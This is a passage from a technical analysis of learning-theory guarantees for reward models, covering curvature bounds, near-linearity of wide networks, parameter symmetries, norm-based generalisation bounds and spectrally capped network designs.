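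Each product takes roughly as much compute as two gradients, so computing 30 products for each of 1,000 responses would take as much as about 60,000 gradients. Training InstructGPT's reward model took between 130,000 and 300,000 gradients in a single pass over the data, so the measurement would take a substantial fraction of the compute used in training.

The measured curvature bound, like the other measured constants, is valid only for the responses and weights tested. Measuring at several points between the pre-trained and trained weights helps, but does not cover the line to the unknown true weights.

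Another test takes less compute and needs no second derivatives. Let θ₀ be the weights before reward training and θ̂ the weights after it. One predicts each reward by linear extrapolation, r(θ₀) + ∇r(θ₀)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ₀), and records the largest error, g. By Taylor's theorem, g is at most α2/2 times the squared distance between the two weight vectors. A ball centred on θ₀ that contains θ̂ has a radius B at least as large as this distance, so α2·B² is at least 2g. With the universal constant set to 1, the part of Theorem A.2's bound that never vanishes is therefore at least √(2g/γ).

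The theorem is informative about reward differences only if this is below 4α0, the largest possible error in a reward difference. The table shows the largest g that meets this condition.

| Value bound α0 | Largest error of the linear extrapolation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.009 |

If rewards range from −5 to 5, an error of more than 0.009 points on a single response makes the guarantee useless, however little training moved the weights. This test needs only the measured range of the rewards and one extra derivative computation per response.

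There appear to be no published measurements of α2, α2/α1², or g for a trained reward model, so it is not known whether any real reward model meets the condition.

### Why wide networks can be nearly linear

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) gives the best theoretical reason to expect a small α2. It shows that for a broad class of networks, the Hessian of the output shrinks as the layers get wider, while the gradient stays roughly the same length.

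Their simplest example has m hidden units and one input x:

f = (1/√m) · Σ vᵢ·σ(wᵢx).

The output weights vᵢ are fixed at 1 or −1, σ is a smooth function such as tanh, and only the weights wᵢ are trained, starting from random values of typical size 1. Each wᵢ affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal and its spectral norm is the size of its largest entry. For tanh and x = 1, this is at most 0.77/√m. The squared length of the gradient is instead the sum of σ′(wᵢ)²/m over all units, which is about 0.46 at any large width.

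The ratio α2/α1² is then about 1.66/√m. The first part of the non-vacuity condition requires it to be below 16γ, which gives a minimum width for each value bound:

| Value bound α0 | Hidden units needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 95,000 |
| 5 | 5.2 million |

Raising α0 by 1 multiplies the required width by about 55. A width of 4,096, common in language models, is enough for rewards between −3 and 3 but not between −5 and 5. These figures are for the most favourable network, and meeting the required width only ensures that the bound is tighter than the trivial one.

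The centre of the ball also matters. Liu and colleagues prove their result for a ball of fixed radius around the random starting weights. With 4,096 units, the starting vector has a length of about 64, so a ball around zero needs at least that radius to contain it. Such a ball also contains the network with wᵢ = vᵢ for every unit, whose reward is 49. A value bound that large makes γ smaller than 10⁻⁴², so the small curvature no longer helps.

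Liu and colleagues prove the same 1/√m rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deeper networks, including convolutional and residual ones, but the constants can be very large. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) states the bound as β·ρ^(3L)/√m, where ρ is the distance from the starting weights, L is the number of layers, and β can grow exponentially with L. For L = 32 and ρ = 2, the factor ρ^(3L) is about 8 × 10²⁸, so even with β = 1 the bound falls below 1 only when the width exceeds about 6 × 10⁵⁷. The true Hessian may be much smaller, but this theorem cannot establish that for any real network.

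The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the model's gradients for two inputs. Liu and colleagues show that it stays constant as the weights change only if the model is linear in its weights. When the kernel is nearly constant during training, it is because a small Hessian keeps the model close to linear over the distance the weights move. That distance doesn't shrink as the width m grows, because there are m weights and each moves by about 1/√m. People often explain the nearly constant kernel by saying that the weights barely move, but this is true only of each weight individually, not of the whole vector.

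### What breaks the argument

The example depends on the factor 1/√m. If the factor is 1/m instead, so that the output is an average over units, the Hessian's norm is at most 0.77/m and the squared gradient is about 0.46/m, so the ratio α2/α1² is 1.66 at every width. To change the reward by one point, training then has to change the individual weights by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network grows, and this changes what the hidden units represent. Researchers call this feature learning, and it can persist even in infinitely wide networks.

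Rescaling the rewards does not solve the problem. Multiplying a network's output by ten divides α2/α1² by ten, but it also multiplies α0 by ten, which shrinks γ exponentially.

Architecture matters too. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian stops shrinking if the output passes through a nonlinear function, or if one hidden layer is narrow. They trained small networks on 60 synthetic data points. With a linear output, the tangent kernel changed less and less as the width rose from 30 to a million, but with a softmax or swish output it always changed substantially. In networks of width 10,000 with one narrow layer, the change shrank roughly with the square root of that layer's width. (These networks used ReLU units, so the theory, which requires second derivatives, doesn't strictly cover them. Each kink is small in a wide network.)

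A standard reward model has a linear output layer, which favours near-linearity, but training it with LoRA introduces new curvature. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + PQ and trains only the small matrices P and Q. Even if the reward is exactly linear in W, with gradient matrix G, it is not linear in P and Q together. Its Hessian with respect to P and Q has the same spectral norm as G, however wide the network is.

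Successful training is not evidence that a network is nearly linear either. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges quickly for some wide networks with nonlinear outputs, even though their Hessians stay large.

### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

The wide-network theorems assume random starting weights, but reward models start from pre-trained ones. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to this case in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They say fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if each step changes the output by about the amount the gradient predicts and the gradients stay close to their values at the start of fine-tuning.

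Their proof requires that an infinitely wide pre-trained model would already solve the task. This is plausible when a prompt turns the task into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. They note that a task with a randomly initialised output layer cannot meet the condition, and a new reward model has such a layer. If the reward model initially gives all responses equal rewards, the derivative of the comparison loss with respect to the reward difference has size 1/2 at any width, but the proof requires it to approach zero as width grows.

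The experiments support this distinction. Across 14 language tasks, a kernel method using gradients at the pre-trained weights compared well with prompt-based fine-tuning but not with standard fine-tuning, which adds a classifier to the final embedding. This was so even though Malladi and colleagues first fitted that classifier with the rest of the network frozen. Training a reward model more closely resembles the standard method. Even with prompts, some tasks did not show kernel behaviour.

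Later papers often make stronger claims. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites earlier experiments as empirical support for the linear approximation in pre-trained language models. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) compared prompt-based fine-tuning with the kernel method on 1 to 1,000 training examples and found a correlation of 0.97 between their test performances. But both methods improve with more data, so their scores would be correlated even if they made different predictions.

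*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* adds a penalty on the distance from the pre-trained weights and compares the resulting model with a linearised one. The table shows results for RoBERTa, trained with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Penalty strength | Distance moved | Gap between the two models' outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
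| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |

The penalty brings the models only slightly closer together. If the gap came from curvature alone, it should shrink with the square of the distance, or about twelvefold between the first row and the last, but it shrank by 28%. The two models also end training at different weights, which contributes to the gap, so one cannot substitute these figures for g. On a second task, film-review sentiment, the gap was larger with a weak penalty than with none.

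The paper's theorem assumes that the gradient and curvature are bounded near the pre-trained weights, so it gives no reason to believe that α2 is small. Its upper bound on the gap also grows with training time and stays above zero even when the curvature is zero.

Models forced to be linear provide another kind of evidence. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model of images and text, both normally and in linearised form. Normal fine-tuning was consistently more accurate, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. The paper also tested the straight-line extrapolation of normally fine-tuned models, the same comparison that defines g, but reported accuracies instead of output errors. Accuracy can stay the same while individual outputs change by far more than 0.009. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*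 (2026) still lists lower single-task accuracy and twice the computation as potential drawbacks of linearised models.

Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning can be linear enough to predict which tasks a model will learn well, but Theorem A.2 requires far more precision when the rewards have a wide range.

### Sharpness during training

Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that curvature depends on the training settings as well as on the network and the data. When they trained networks using the whole data set at every step, the sharpness typically rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed near that level while the loss continued to fall unevenly. On a quadratic loss with curvature s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. This factor exceeds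 1 in size when s is above 2/η, so gradient descent becomes unstable.

A smaller step size therefore allows a higher sharpness. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and with η = 0.001 it is 2,000. In follow-up work in 2022, Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect for the Adam optimiser. Its limit is about 38/η at the usual momentum setting, and it applies to the curvature after rescaling it the way Adam rescales its steps.

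This is evidence against a fixed smoothness constant for the loss, but the link to α2 is indirect. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* attributes much of the change to the outer-product part of the Hessian. In networks with two and four layers trained on small images, the sum of that part's eigenvalues closely followed the squared length of the parameter vector, which first fell and then rose. The growth is therefore mainly in the gradient of the output.

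A growing gradient still implies some curvature. If the gradient norm for one response grows from 64 to 128 while the weights move a distance of 17, then α2 is at least 64/17, or about 3.8. Sharpness gives a simpler check for reward models. If training starts with equal rewards for all responses, every pair starts at the maximum logistic slope of 1/4. If the reward were linear, sharpness could then never exceed its starting value, so any rise above that value shows that the reward is curved.

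It's unclear how much sharpness rises when people train reward models. With a step size of 0.00001, the sharpness limit for plain gradient descent is 200,000, and a run of 500 steps may end long before sharpness gets that high. Training on small random batches also tends to keep sharpness lower.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Theorists of optimisation have a weaker condition than a fixed curvature bound. Zhang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, call a loss ℓ (L0, L1)-smooth if

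‖∇²ℓ(θ)‖ ≤ L0 + L1·‖∇ℓ(θ)‖.

The curvature may then be large wherever the gradient is large. The function e^θ satisfies this with L0 = 0 and L1 = 1, although no single constant bounds its second derivative over the whole line. Zhang and colleagues proposed the condition after training a recurrent language model and finding that the local curvature rose and fell with the length of the gradient. In *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, Crawshaw and colleagues (2022) found that this relationship differed between parameters in transformers, and proposed a version of the condition with separate constants for each coordinate.

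None of the reward-learning guarantees discussed so far uses this condition. Zhu and colleagues, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all assume a single α2 for the whole ball.

Simply replacing the curvature bound in Theorem A.2 with (L0, L1)-smoothness would achieve little. The evidence for this condition concerns the loss, whose gradient becomes small near a minimum, while the reward's gradient usually doesn't. If we assumed the condition for the reward, the gradient bound would imply α2 ≤ L0 + L1·α1, which is again a fixed curvature bound.

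The condition could still be useful in a local proof, where the gradient near the trained weights would replace the maximum over the ball. However, it allows the gradient to grow by a factor of about e^(L1·ρ) over a distance ρ. This factor is 24 million for L1 = 1 and ρ = 17, so a local proof would need L1 to be at most about 1/17. The non-vacuity condition is slightly stricter. For α0 = 5, α1 = 64 and L0 = 0, its first part requires L1 to be below 0.046, so the gradient may change by less than 5% of its length per unit of distance.

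## Models with more parameters than comparisons

Theorem A.2 depends on d, the number of trainable parameters, as well as on the bounds on a reward model's value, gradient and curvature. Most reward models have far more parameters than training comparisons, so the theorem fails for them even if all three bounds are moderate.

### Parameters per comparison

Apart from the confidence term, the statistical part of the error bound is √(d/n)/γ. The table shows its size for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 100,000 comparisons, with rewards between −1 and 1 and C = 1. The adapter uses LoRA with a rank of about 16 on every layer's weight matrices.

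| What developers train | Parameters d | d/n | Statistical part of the bound | Comparisons needed to match the linear head's d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | 4,096 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 100,000 |
| LoRA adapter | 40 million | 400 | 190 | 980 million |
| All weights | 8 billion | 80,000 | 2,700 | 195 billion |

A small change to the proof improves the last two rows. The label noise is a weighted sum of n gradients, one for each comparison, so it can push the estimate in at most n directions, even when d is larger. We can therefore replace d with the smaller of d and n, so the ratio never exceeds 1.

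A ratio of 1 is still too large for the bound to be informative. With the more careful constant of C = 0.5, the bound is 1/(2γ), which is 4.8 for α0 = 1 and about 11,000 for α0 = 5. For a linear reward, the largest possible errors are 4 and 20, and 1/(2γ) exceeds the largest possible error for every α0.

This limitation comes only partly from the proof. If the n gradients are linearly independent, a linear reward can fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, so no label can be checked against the other comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound (Theorem 3.10): for linear rewards with d features, no method can guarantee a policy loss below a constant times Λ·√(d/n) on every problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. This result requires n to be at least a multiple of d, so it doesn't cover overparameterised models, but it implies that a much better guarantee has to use some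 further property of the problem.

### Directions the comparisons leave untested

The data matrix Σ is d × d, but it is an average of n outer products, each of rank 1, so its rank is at most n. When d exceeds n, at least d − n of its eigenvalues are zero, which is 99.75% of them for the adapter and over 99.998% for the full model. Chen and colleagues' bound requires the smallest eigenvalue to be positive, so it does not apply in these cases.

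For example, a linear reward might have three weights and be trained on two comparisons, with feature differences (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Moving the weights along (1, 1, −1) changes neither reward difference, so the data provide no information about that direction. A third comparison with feature difference (1, 1, 0) would provide that information, because the same move changes its reward difference by 2. Well-chosen comparisons can remove such untested directions one at a time.

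### Changes that affect no reward

Other directions stay untested however much data one collects. Suppose a family of changes to the weights, indexed by a number t, leaves the reward of every response the same, and t = 0 means no change. Let v be the direction in which the weights start to move as t increases from zero. Since the reward is constant along the family, its derivative is zero:

∇r_θ(s, a)ᵀv = 0 for every prompt s and response a.

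Every gradient is then orthogonal to v, and so is every gradient of a reward difference, so Σv = 0 for any set of comparisons. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove that, for networks with smooth activation functions, a smooth family of parameter changes leaves the loss the same on every data set if and only if its direction is orthogonal to the loss gradient of every possible example at every parameter vector.

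The simplest case is a single ReLU unit, r = v·ReLU(wx), with w = 2 and v = 3. For positive x the reward is 6x. Doubling w and halving v leaves it at 6x, as does any other positive factor. The direction of this change is (2, −3), the gradient is (3x, 2x), and their product is 6x − 6x = 0. (ReLU has a kink at zero, but the argument works wherever the gradient exists.)

Attention layers have a larger symmetry. The score for two tokens depends on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix g therefore leaves every score unchanged if W_K is adjusted to compensate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this symmetry and several of the others in the table. The last column gives the number of zero eigenvalues that each symmetry generally adds to Σ.

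| Part of the network | Change that leaves every reward the same | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Multiply the incoming weights by c > 0 and divide the outgoing ones by c | 1 per unit |
| Query and key matrices, head size k | Apply an invertible k × k matrix to one and undo it in the other | k² per head |
| Value and output matrices, head size k | The same | k² per head |
| LoRA factors P and Q, rank r | Apply an invertible r × r matrix to one and undo it in the other | r² per adapted matrix |
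| tanh unit | Reverse the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights | None |
| Any hidden layer | Swap two units along with their weights | None |

The last two changes are discrete, so they produce separate parameter vectors that compute the same function, but no direction in which the weights can change continuously without changing that function. The smallest eigenvalue in the earlier tanh example could therefore be positive.

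*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that the changes to the attention heads can be chosen separately in each transformer block, so the number of zero eigenvalues is summed over the blocks. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, each with 8 value heads of size 128, has about 4.2 million zero eigenvalues from its value and output matrices alone. The queries and keys may add far fewer, because many current models rotate them by angles that depend on each token's position. The matrix g must then commute with all the rotations, which leaves 128 directions per key head instead of 16,384. A rank-16 adapter on seven matrices in each of the 32 layers has about 57,000 zero eigenvalues from its own factors.

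The "true parameter vector" θ* is therefore not unique. If one vector reproduces the human choice probabilities, so does every other vector in its family. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that the loss is also constant over each such family.

As with the tanh network's duplicates, weighting the parameter error by Σ doesn't fully solve this problem. In the ReLU example, the weights (4.84, 1.24) give the same rewards as (2, 3), but if all comparisons are between the inputs 1 and 0, the weighted error between the two vectors is 5.0. The weight vectors that give these rewards form a curve. The weighting removes only error along the tangent to this curve at (2, 3), and the curve bends away from the tangent.

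### Repairing the parameter bound

Zhu and colleagues handle a singular data matrix by adding λI to it. They recommend a λ of about (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms of the linear bound equal. The regularised bound is valid even in untested directions, because the parameter ball limits λ‖e‖² to at most 4λB², but in those directions it adds nothing to the assumption that θ* lies in the ball. Chen and colleagues overlook this limit when they argue that the error can become arbitrarily large in an untested direction and that the regularised bound is therefore meaningless there too.

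Regularisation is more useful in combination with the effective dimension, which counts a direction according to how well the data cover it:

d_λ = sum over j of s_j / (s_j + λ), where s_j are the eigenvalues of Σ.

A direction adds nearly 1 to d_λ if its eigenvalue is far above λ, and nearly 0 if its eigenvalue is far below λ. The proof of Lemma 3.1 bounds the trace of a certain matrix by d/n. That trace equals d_λ/n, so the lemma also holds with d_λ in place of d, although the paper does not state it this way.

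Suppose the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on for all 8 billion parameters of a linear reward. (A network that is very nearly linear in its weights would behave similarly.) With 100,000 comparisons, rewards between −1 and 1, and the best choice of λ in each case, the lemma gives:

| Radius B | Effective dimension | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 116 | 0.40 |
| 1,500 | 2,300 | 1.8 |

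Both bounds are below 2, the largest possible error of a model that scores every response equally, though the second is only just below. A guarantee for a model with 8 billion parameters need not be vacuous if the eigenvalues fall quickly and the ball is small.

One can estimate the eigenvalues of Σ without storing it, because its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the n × n matrix of inner products between gradients, divided by n. For 1,000 comparisons, this matrix has only a million entries. But the effective dimension of a sample cannot exceed the sample's size, so a small sample may give too low an estimate. For a nonlinear network, using the effective dimension does not change the residual term from curvature.

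Another repair is to treat equivalent parameter vectors as a single point and measure the smallest distance between the two sets of equivalent vectors. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses gradient-based optimisation to search for invertible changes that align large transformers. It keeps permutations fixed at the result of an earlier matching step because learning them is inefficient for large models. This kind of search can compare two known models, but it can't measure the distance to the true reward, whose weights are unknown.

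A simpler option is to pick one member of each family in advance. For the ReLU unit, training with infinitesimally small gradient steps never changes w² − v², so one could define θ* as the member of its family with the same value of w² − v² as the starting weights. Nguyen and Montúfar show that this does not always work. A two-layer linear network with 2 × 2 matrices has four independent symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, so fixing those quantities does not single out one point in the four-dimensional family. Ordinary training also breaks the conservation laws, because it takes finite steps and often uses Adam or weight decay.

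Removing symmetries barely reduces the number of untested directions. In the 8-billion-parameter example, symmetries in the value and output matrices account for 4.2 million directions, about 0.05% of the total. A theorem that also covers the rest should bound the error in rewards instead of parameters, and its strength then depends on how many different functions the network can represent.

### Measuring capacity by the size of the weights

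A network with many small weights may be able to represent fewer distinct functions than its parameter count suggests. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used this idea in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Their bound is for classifiers, but it carries over to comparisons if the margin is the winner's lead in reward. Leaving out logarithms, constants and the confidence term, it is

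error rate on new pairs ≤ (share of training pairs with a lead below m) + X·R/(m·√n),

where X is the typical length of an input and

R = (product of all s_k) × (sum over k of (b_k/s_k)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here s_k is the spectral norm of layer k, and b_k measures how far the layer's weight matrix is from a reference matrix, as the sum of the row lengths of their difference. The analyst must choose the reference before seeing the data, and pre-trained weights qualify. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both R and the leads by ten, so it does not affect the bound.

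A plain network with 32 layers, each 4,096 units wide, has about 540 million weights. If fine-tuning moves each weight by about 0.0002 in a random direction, as in the earlier estimate for 500 small steps, b_k is about 59. If the spectral norms, input lengths and margin are all 1, the second term is 34 for 100,000 comparisons. It falls below 1 at about 110 million comparisons, roughly a fifth of the number of weights.

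The bound can therefore be better than one based on the number of parameters. But if every spectral norm is 2, the second term for 100,000 comparisons is about 70 billion instead of 34.

### How the norm-based bounds fared

Researchers tested these bounds extensively between 2019 and 2024, mostly on image classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the norms grew so fast with training set size that some of the bounds got worse with more data, even though the test error fell.

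They also showed that the problem goes beyond particular norms. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for all functions in a set at once. Suppose a useful feature adds 1 point to the winner's lead in every pair, and irrelevant details the model has memorised add another 3 points in each training pair. In new pairs the details are unfamiliar and add about zero, so the model ranks the responses correctly. Reversing the irrelevant details in every training pair changes the lead to 1 − 3 = −2, so the model gets every reversed pair wrong.

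If the reversed pairs are as likely as the originals, a uniform bound has to allow for this failure. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems of this type in which gradient descent learns well but every uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even when it covers only the functions that training produces. The Rademacher bound on a reward model's excess loss is also a uniform convergence bound, so it can be nearly vacuous for the same reason.

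Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). Many norm-based measures predicted poorly which networks would do better on new data, and some tended to rank the worse networks higher. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) argues that a correct theory should not fail badly in any setting it covers, even if its average correlation is good. No measure tested in that paper met this standard.

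*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2024) explains part of this pattern. An overparameterised network can fit random labels perfectly, so a network with no training errors may have learned real preferences or memorised random labels. A bound computed only from the network and its training data has to hold in both cases, and the paper proves that such a bound cannot be tight in all settings. A tighter bound has to use information about the training algorithm or the data distribution.

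*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) examined whether the measures stay stable under small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance. It focused on the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path through the network and is a strong candidate because rescaling a ReLU unit leaves it unchanged. For an image classifier trained on small data sets, the path norm was about 10⁵ under gradient descent with momentum and about 0.1 under Adam at the same step size. Reducing Adam's step size from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. The test error was similar throughout.

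The path norm also kept changing after the classifiers reached 100% training accuracy. It slowly declined with momentum, but rose from about 0.01 to about 1 with Adam. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels, the path norm rose or fell depending on Adam's step size.

They also prove a result for networks whose outputs do not depend on the scale of their weights, as can happen with normalisation layers. Training such a network with a constant step size and weight decay gives exactly the same predictions at every step as training it with exponentially growing step sizes, but the lengths of the weight vectors can differ by orders of magnitude. Any capacity measure that depends on those lengths therefore gives different values for models that make identical predictions. For a reward model, one should check that a measure stays the same under every symmetry of the network.

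### Norm-based bounds for transformers

Edelman and colleagues extended norm-based bounds to transformers in 2022, and Trauger and Tewari removed their dependence on text length in 2024. The newest versions adapt to the trained weights. In *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) measure each matrix by its singular values and let the analyst choose a measure for each matrix after training. They combine the query and key matrices into one, which removes the query–key symmetry.

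The table compares the main terms of the three bounds when the only limit is on the spectral norms. L is the number of layers, N is the width, and C is the worst-case growth from one layer to the next. The numbers use L = 32, N = 4,096 and n = 100,000, with logarithms and unspecified constants set to 1.

| Bound | Main term | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauger and Tewari | C^L·L^(3/2)·N^(3/2)/√n | 150,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
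| Edelman and colleagues | C^L·L^(3/2)·N/√n | 2,300 | 10¹³ |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | √L·N/√n | 73 | 73 |

Removing the factor C^L is a large improvement, but the new term is √(L·N²/n), and L·N² is a third of the number of weights in the model's layers, so the bound again depends on the parameter count. If every matrix has rank r, the term becomes √(r·L·N/n), which is 4.6 for rank 16 and 1.1 for rank 1. Both values are above 0.69, the loss of a reward model that gives all responses the same score. The low-rank version also doesn't apply to LoRA, which makes only the change to each matrix low-rank, while the full matrix usually keeps a high rank.

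Sakai and Imaizumi computed the main terms of their own bound and of Edelman and colleagues' bound for a family of small BERT models. Sakai and Imaizumi's terms grew more slowly with depth and width. Measuring matrices by rank was the best choice for every model, so the experiment did not show a benefit from the more flexible measures. They say the full bounds are probably "numerically vacuous" at these scales. Their theorem also leaves out residual connections and the usual normalisation layers, which real reward models have.

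*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives faster rates and relaxes the assumption that features are bounded, allowing even heavy-tailed ones. The weaker assumption could help where a fixed value bound is hard to defend. But a faster rate helps only with enough data, because it typically replaces √(complexity/n) with complexity/n, which is larger whenever the complexity exceeds n, the number of comparisons.

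### Why smooth models need many parameters

Parameter-error bounds get looser as a model gains parameters, but Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives a reason to want more of them. The smallest input-Lipschitz constant the law allows, √(nD/p) for n data points with inputs of dimension D, shrinks as the number of parameters p grows.

The proof starts with a single function with input-Lipschitz constant K. The law assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. This function typically deviates by about K/√D, so it can match the noise in n labels only with a probability of about exp(−nD/K²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nD/K². Solving for K gives the law,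 which is that K must be at least about √(nD/p).

The proof uses the gradient bound α1 when counting functions, because α1 determines how finely the parameter ball must be divided. Since α1 appears only inside a logarithm, even the value of 3 × 10³⁹ calculated earlier for a 32-layer network would weaken the law by only a factor of about 10. The gradient assumption therefore has little effect here, although it makes Theorem A.2 useless for deep networks.

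Under the law, a model trained on 100,000 comparisons with inputs of dimension 4,096 needs at least about 410 million parameters to have a constant of order 1. The minimum constant is about 3.2 for an adapter with 40 million trainable parameters and about 0.23 for a model with 8 billion. If the input is the full set of token vectors for a 500-token text, D is about 2 million, and the minimum for 8 billion parameters rises to about 5. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. They also depend on text varying in all D dimensions, but real text probably varies in far fewer, which would lower the minimum.

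The law applies only to models that fit the noise. Reward-model data contain plenty of noise, but a single pass of training may stop before the model fits much of it. The law also gives only a minimum sensitivity to input. A small model that fits the noise must be sensitive, but a large one can be just as sensitive because the law doesn't guarantee that training finds the smooth solution.

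## Building networks that satisfy the bounds

Training may not find a smooth reward model even when one exists, but a developer can restrict the network so that some of the bounds hold for every parameter vector training can reach. The designs in the table differ in how much of Assumption A.1 they guarantee.

| Design | Value (α0) | Gradient in the weights (α1) | Curvature in the weights (α2) | Input-Lipschitz constant |
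|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features, weights kept in a ball | Yes | Yes | Yes, it is zero | Only with the features as input |
| Adapter with a norm limit | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Plain network, cap on every layer's spectral norm | Yes | Yes | Only with smooth activations | Yes |
| Transformer with capped layers and modified attention | Yes, for token vectors of limited size | Yes, for token vectors of limited size | Only with smooth activations | Yes, for token vectors of limited size |

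### A linear head on frozen features

Freezing the language model and training only the final layer gives a linear reward, which Lemma 3.1 covers exactly. After each gradient step, the developer rescales the weight vector θ to length B if it is longer than B. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate in the lemma because the loss and the set of allowed weight vectors are both convex. If the features have length at most L, the curvature of the loss never exceeds L², so a step size of 1/L² is small enough for convergence.

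The developer also has to choose B. When the features have length 64, as in the earlier RMSNorm example, keeping the rewards between −1 and 1 requires B = 1/64. The developer can drop Zhu and colleagues' condition that the entries of θ sum to zero, because the lemma's proof uses only the length of θ.

The drawback is that the true reward must be linear in whatever features pre-training produced. Some evidence from image classification suggests that this can matter a lot. In *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) adapted an image classifier to read house numbers. Training only the classification head preserved accuracy on the original images but gave poor accuracy on house numbers. With LoRA, the classifier read house numbers well, but its accuracy on the original images fell from around 80% to less than 10%.

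### Adapters with a norm limit

Wang and colleagues' own method, NB-LoRA, did well on both tasks. Like LoRA, it adds a low-rank change to a weight matrix, but no singular value of the change can exceed a limit set in advance. The change has the form

2·P·S·Q, where PᵀP + QQᵀ = I

and S is a diagonal matrix of the limits. With rank 1, the squared lengths of P and Q sum to 1, so twice the product of their lengths is at most 1, and the change can stretch a vector by no more than the single entry of S. A formula called the Cayley transform turns any two unrestricted matrices into a P and Q that satisfy the condition, so ordinary gradient descent works without a projection step. Wang and colleagues prove that the method can still reach every change within the limits.

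Bounding the adapter's norm with NB-LoRA seems to have little downside. Fine-tuned on maths problems, Llama-3-70B reached a best GSM8K accuracy of 87.1% with NB-LoRA and 86.2% with LoRA. At the highest of three learning rates, LoRA failed to train, while NB-LoRA still reached 83.3%. NB-LoRA used about 6% more memory and 9% more training time than LoRA. These are not reward-modelling tasks, but the adapter would work the same way in a reward model.

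The limit keeps the weights within a ball of known radius around their pre-trained values. Adapting seven matrices in each of 32 layers makes 224 changes, and if each has a Frobenius norm of at most 0.1, the total distance stays below 1.5. Capping each change also prevents much of the worst-case growth in the product of the layers' spectral norms. If a plain network has 32 layers with spectral norm 1, and no change has a spectral norm above 0.1, that product stays below about 21.

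The reward's derivatives inside this ball still need a bound, and we must choose which numbers count as parameters. If they are the unrestricted matrices behind P and Q, the adapter adds curvature. If they are the entries of the adapted weight matrices, that curvature disappears, and the straight line between two allowed changes stays within the norm limit (though changes along it can have twice the rank), but the dimension d in the error bound becomes the number of weights in the full matrices.

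### Capping every layer

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to keep a layer's spectral norm at or below 1:

- A penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls all singular values of W towards 1. It competes with the training loss, so it guarantees nothing.
- A parameterisation computes W from unrestricted numbers with a formula whose result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of M − Mᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix M.
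- A modified optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes each step along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Another option is to take an ordinary training step and then bring the matrix's singular values back within a cap. Suppose the cap is 1 and the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by 3, which leaves 1, 0.33 and 0.17. A hard cap lowers only the 3, which leaves 1, 1 and 0.5, so it changes the layer less.

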